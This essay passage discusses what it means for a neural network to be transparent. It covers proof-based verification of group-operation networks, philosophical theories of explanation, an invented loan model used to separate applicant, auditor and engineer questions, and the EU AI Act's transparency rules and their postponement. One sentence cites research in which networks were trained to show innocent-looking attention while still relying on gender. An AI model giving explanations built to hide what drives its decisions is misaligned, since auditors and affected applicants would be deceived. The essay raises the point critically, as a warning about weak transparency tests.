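*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses compact proofs to examine a disagreement between two teams about how networks had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. One team's explanation was that the networks multiply matrices that represent the rearrangements. The other's was that they use sets of rearrangements that share a property, such as moving the first object to third place. Both teams had found real patterns in the networks' units,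 but neither had fully described how the units work together.

Wu and colleagues proposed an account that includes both patterns and tested it on 100 networks. Proofs based on the shared-property account could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. Proofs based on their own account guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy for about half of the networks, in a third of the time it took to test every input, but almost none for the rest. They inspected the failures and found that many of those networks did not fit their account.

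The causal tests had been less informative. The paper that proposed the shared-property account had supported it with interventions, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same interventions on a network for which that account could not be true. Wu and colleagues also warn against treating a guarantee of 0% as a refutation, because someone might find a better way to turn the same explanation into a proof. A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, though another explanation might also yield one.

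### Explanations at different levels

Williams and colleagues question the assumption that a network must have one true decomposition. Biologists explain behaviour by the firing of nerve cells, and that firing by the opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane. Both accounts describe mechanisms, and neither makes the other false. Similarly, a network can use something like remainders to narrow down the answer to a sum, and carry out that process with the Clock.

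Hypotheses A and B are also compatible if A is meant to predict only whether the output is above 0.5. This version of A follows from B by treating counts of 1 and 2 alike. If A is meant to predict the exact output, it is wrong.

Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude this harmless kind of variety by comparing only explanations that have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way. But they mention that physics has alternatives even at one level, since the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics make the same predictions using different basic quantities. Researchers who want explanations only for prediction and control may not mind having several.

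Hypothesis C is still not an acceptable alternative. Under C, the network has a separate record of x1, which h1 and h2 do not contain, so C is not a coarser version of B. Only h3 contains such a record, and deleting h3 leaves every output unchanged.

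## Is there one standard, or does it depend on the purpose?

How well Hypothesis A explains the exclusive-or network depends on what someone wants to predict. Some philosophers and computer scientists similarly think a network can be transparent only to particular people for a particular purpose. Critics can reply that this makes it too easy to call a network transparent. Others doubt that transparency matters much in itself.

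### Explanations as answers to questions

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen set out the best-known theory of this kind in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He holds that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that every such question has three parts. The topic is the fact that needs explaining. The contrast class is the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind. The relevance relation determines what counts as a reason, such as a cause or a purpose. An answer has the form

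P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A,

where P is the topic, X is the contrast class, and A is a true statement that is relevant to both in the way the questioner intends.

The same output can therefore need different explanations, depending on the question. The exclusive-or network returns 0 for the input (1, 1). If someone asks why it returned 0 and not 2, the answer is that h2 was active and cancelled h1. If someone asks why it returned 0 here but 1 for (0, 1), it may be enough to say that the first input is 1 instead of 0.

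Van Fraassen used the theory to reply to Bromberger's flagpole example. In his story, a man builds a tower exactly high enough for its shadow to reach a certain terrace at sunset. The geometry is the same as for the flagpole, but here the length of the shadow does explain the height of the tower, because the question is about the builder's purpose.

### Partial transparency

Creel makes a similar argument about computing. She says that just one of her three forms of transparency can be enough for a particular goal, so researchers should aim for the form a task needs even when full transparency is impossible. In one of her examples, a network diagnoses patients by weighing thousands of small factors. LIME can give doctors a short list of reasons for one diagnosis, such as sneezing, a headache and no fatigue for flu. Doctors could use the list to notice that the network was, say, treating toe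 injuries as a sign of short sight, whereas a record of the network's own steps would be useless to them. An engineer looking for a fault inside the network would learn little from the list, which the network itself never makes.

In another of Creel's examples, Google researchers generated pictures of what an image network had learned to recognize as a "dumbbell". The pictures included arms, probably because the training photographs showed people lifting the weights. The pictures revealed a problem with the data but didn't show which units to change, so the usual remedy would be to retrain the network with photographs of dumbbells on their own.

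Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, sorts what people need to know into four kinds of question, using a scheme that David Marr developed to explain vision. What-questions ask which outputs a system gives for which inputs. Why-questions ask which facts about the world those outputs depend on. How-questions ask about the steps in between, and where-questions ask about the hardware that carries them out. In a bank that uses a model to assess loans, a clerk asks what-questions, such as what format to use for a date of birth. Applicants and regulators mostly ask why, and engineers ask how and where.

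Zednik points out that people who ask why a system behaves as it does may need to look outside it, at the world it learned from. He retells a probably apocryphal story about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. The photographs of friendly tanks were all sunny and those of enemy tanks all cloudy, so the network learned to recognise the weather, and a commander could not have discovered this from a list of its weights.

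Beaudouin and colleagues add that too much detail can do harm. If a partly self-driving car has not recognised a cyclist, the driver needs to know that immediately and needs no other detail. Crash investigators would need a full record of the car's decisions. Beaudouin and colleagues would therefore choose the level of explanation based on who will receive it, how much harm the system could do, what the law requires and what the explanation would cost.

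### One loan model, three questions

A small invented network shows how far these questions can come apart. It has three inputs: monthly income m and monthly debt repayments d, both in thousands of euros, and b, which is 1 for people born abroad and 0 for everyone else. It computes

h1 = ReLU(4 − m)

h2 = ReLU(d + b − 1)

risk = h1 + h2,

and the bank refuses a loan if the risk is above 1. An applicant born abroad earns €3,500 a month and repays €800. The table shows the result and the effect of three separate changes.

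| Application | h1 | h2 | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | Refused |
| Income of €3,800 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Approved |
| Repayments of €500 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Approved |
| Born in the country | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Approved |

The applicant wants to know what would have changed the decision. The second row is a true and useful answer, and the bank can find it by querying the model. The model doesn't need to meet any of the five standards for this, though applicants could work out the answer themselves if it met the simulation standard. Finding the smallest change that would reverse the decision is generally harder with a large network than with a decision tree.

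Secrecy may be the only obstacle to transparency. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) notes that a proprietary system may be transparent to its creators and still be a black box for everyone else. European data protection law gives people some right to information about automated decisions. In a 2025 case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that disclosing a complex formula does not satisfy this right. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how different personal data would have changed the result.

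An auditor who wants to know whether the model discriminates by place of birth only needs to change b and leave everything else alone, as in the last row. A real bank would probably leave birthplace out, but a network might infer it from postcodes and other data, and the auditor would then have no input to change. The auditor could still compare refusal rates between the two groups using only outputs and a record of where people were born. Goyal and colleagues found that seeing a network's internals improved such comparisons very little. But the auditor needs to read and change the activations to establish that the network has inferred birthplace and uses it. Meeting the access standard makes that test possible, and the causal standard describes what a good result would be.

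Even then, the auditor may miss unfairness in the data. Creel discusses programs that use past arrests to predict whether a defendant will offend again. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, the program will rate that group as riskier, and the auditor won't be able to tell why from its algorithm or code. A bank's records could have a similar flaw if the bank once charged immigrants higher interest, causing more of them to default. The auditor would then have to find out how the bank collected its data, which none of the five standards covers.

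The engineer has to remove the effect of birthplace without damaging the rest of the model. Setting the weight from b to h2 to zero does this. The applicant's risk falls to 0.5, and nothing changes for people born in the country. Someone who knew only that h2 tends to be higher for people born abroad might delete the whole unit. The bank would then approve a person born in the country who earns €4,000 and repays €3,000, because that person's risk would fall from 2 to 0. The engineer therefore needs an account that meets the causal standard.

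Zednik gives a real example of such a repair, by Bau and colleagues in 2018. They studied a network that generates pictures of churches and found units that responded to trees. They could add or remove trees by switching those units on or off. They also improved the pictures by switching off units that produced unwanted textures.

We can't answer any of the three questions with the derivation standard, because the same derivation would apply to a network trained on fair records and a network trained on biased records.

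### The case for one demanding standard

The applicant's explanation shows the danger of letting the standard depend on the purpose. An income of €3,800 would indeed have secured the loan, but a bank that always gave this kind of explanation could call its model transparent without ever mentioning that a different birthplace alone would also have changed the decision. The builder of a model can choose a purpose the model already serves, pass the test for that purpose, and then call the model transparent, which reassures people about things the test didn't cover. Pruthi and colleagues showed how easily this can happen when they trained networks to produce attention that looked innocent while the networks still relied on gender.

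Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon made a similar objection to van Fraassen in 1987. They argued that if nothing limits the relevance relation, almost any true statement can explain any other. Suppose someone asks why President Kennedy died on the day he did and considers the influence of the stars relevant. A correct description of the planets' positions at his birth then counts as an answer. On this view, a theory of explanation has to say which kinds of relevance are genuine, regardless of what the questioner thinks.

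A single demanding standard for all networks would stop builders from choosing an easy test, and "transparent" would mean the same thing for a loan model as for a chatbot. But it is hard to find one standard that serves every purpose. No large network could pass the simulation standard, and people who can read a model's formula do not always catch its mistakes. A network could pass the causal standard with an account that only specialists can use, and a loan applicant would still not know what to do. Even if a network had to meet both standards, an auditor would still not know where the data came from.

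The objection is strongest when the builder chooses the question. In Zednik's account, the questions come from the people who rely on a model or have to live with its decisions, and a bank that answers a loan applicant's question, however well, still hasn't answered the auditor's. Purpose-relative transparency is still open to abuse if a builder leaves the purpose out. Others can check the claim that applicants can find out which changes would get them a loan, but a builder who says only "our model is transparent" could mean that or much more.

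### Whether transparency is needed at all

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether there is a black box problem to solve. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. Treating interpretability as the problem makes them overlook other ways to achieve those ends. Someone who specifies one of the five standards can avoid the charge of vagueness, but still has to show that meeting that standard would help achieve their end.

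The loan model gives Krishnan some support, because the auditor could detect discrimination by birthplace without looking inside it. One of Creel's examples does too, although Creel defends transparency. Cosmologists implemented the same calculation in two standard software packages and, by comparing the results, found coding errors that colleagues using the packages had missed.

Other ways of checking a model work less well when nobody knows what to look for or when the right answers are unavailable. Reading the terms of the pneumonia model let doctors find a danger that tests on more records from the same hospitals would have missed, because asthma patients there did have a lower risk of dying. Creel describes a harder case at the Large Hadron Collider, where algorithms keep about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second. Physicists cannot go back and examine all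 the discarded collisions, and some want sorting procedures they can understand.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a middle position on medicine, arguing that opacity is a problem to the extent that it threatens efforts to ensure that a model works beyond the setting where researchers developed it or to help doctors and models make good decisions together. Grote compares post-hoc explanation with designing the model to be interpretable and with reliabilism, the view that a proven record of reliability can justify trusting a model nobody understands. The pneumonia model shows why a model's record has to come from conditions like those in which doctors will use it.

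### The comparison with human deciders

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues argue that it is a double standard to demand more transparency of algorithms than of people. A loan officer can give reasons for refusing an application but cannot describe the brain activity behind the refusal, and the reasons people sincerely give for their decisions are sometimes wrong. Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations of an algorithm's decisions should likewise give reasons, and normally need not describe its inner workings.

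In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli later defends the practical consequence of this view. Zerilli admits that current methods often give explanations that people can interpret but that do not faithfully describe how the network computes its answer. Zerilli considers this broadly the right approach, though many researchers regard it as a failing.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2021) that a double standard is sometimes right. They describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people, and discuss automated transport. One possible reason is that a driverless car might mistake a pedestrian for a shadow because of a few pixels, and every car with the same software might repeat the mistake. Engineers cannot prevent that without learning what in the system caused the mistake. When a human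 driver makes the same mistake, others understand roughly how it could happen and how common it is.

If a bank replaces fifty loan officers with one model, a fault in the model can affect every applicant, whereas one officer's prejudices affect only the applicants that officer handles. Engineers can also run experiments on the model's internals that nobody could run on a loan officer's brain, so it is reasonable to ask for a fuller explanation of the model when those experiments are practical. These reasons don't show that applicants need an account of the internals. Zednik objects that Zerilli and colleagues see opacity as an obstacle only for a system's developers, and overlook how many other people have to understand something about the system.

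### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, ties transparency to a purpose. Article 13, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a bank. The developer, which the law calls the provider, must also supply clear and complete instructions covering matters such as the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", any features that help to explain its output.

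Article 13 does not require any of the five standards. A provider need not give the bank the weights or an account of the mechanism if the bank's staff can interpret and use the scores properly without them. In Zednik's example, the person who decides on a loan has to know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. The provider could explain this in the instructions even if nobody understands the network's mechanism. Article 13 also imposes no direct duty to the applicant. For certain decisions, Article 86 gives people a separate right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the bank of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

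The law fixes the purpose, so a provider cannot choose an easier one. But it requires only "an appropriate type and degree of transparency", and someone has to judge what is appropriate. For most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III), which includes evaluating people's creditworthiness, providers assess their own compliance. Technical standards could make this requirement more definite, since the law presumes that a system complies if it follows officially published ones. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and only one such standard had appeared, on quality management.

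*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, leaves the wording of Article 13 unchanged but postpones its application, partly because of the missing standards. Article 13 will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of such products. For some of these products, the European Commission may limit the requirement where other EU laws give at least equal protection.

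The amended Act also exempts systems put on the market or into service before these dates, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private bank that starts using a loan model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design will not have to meet Article 13.
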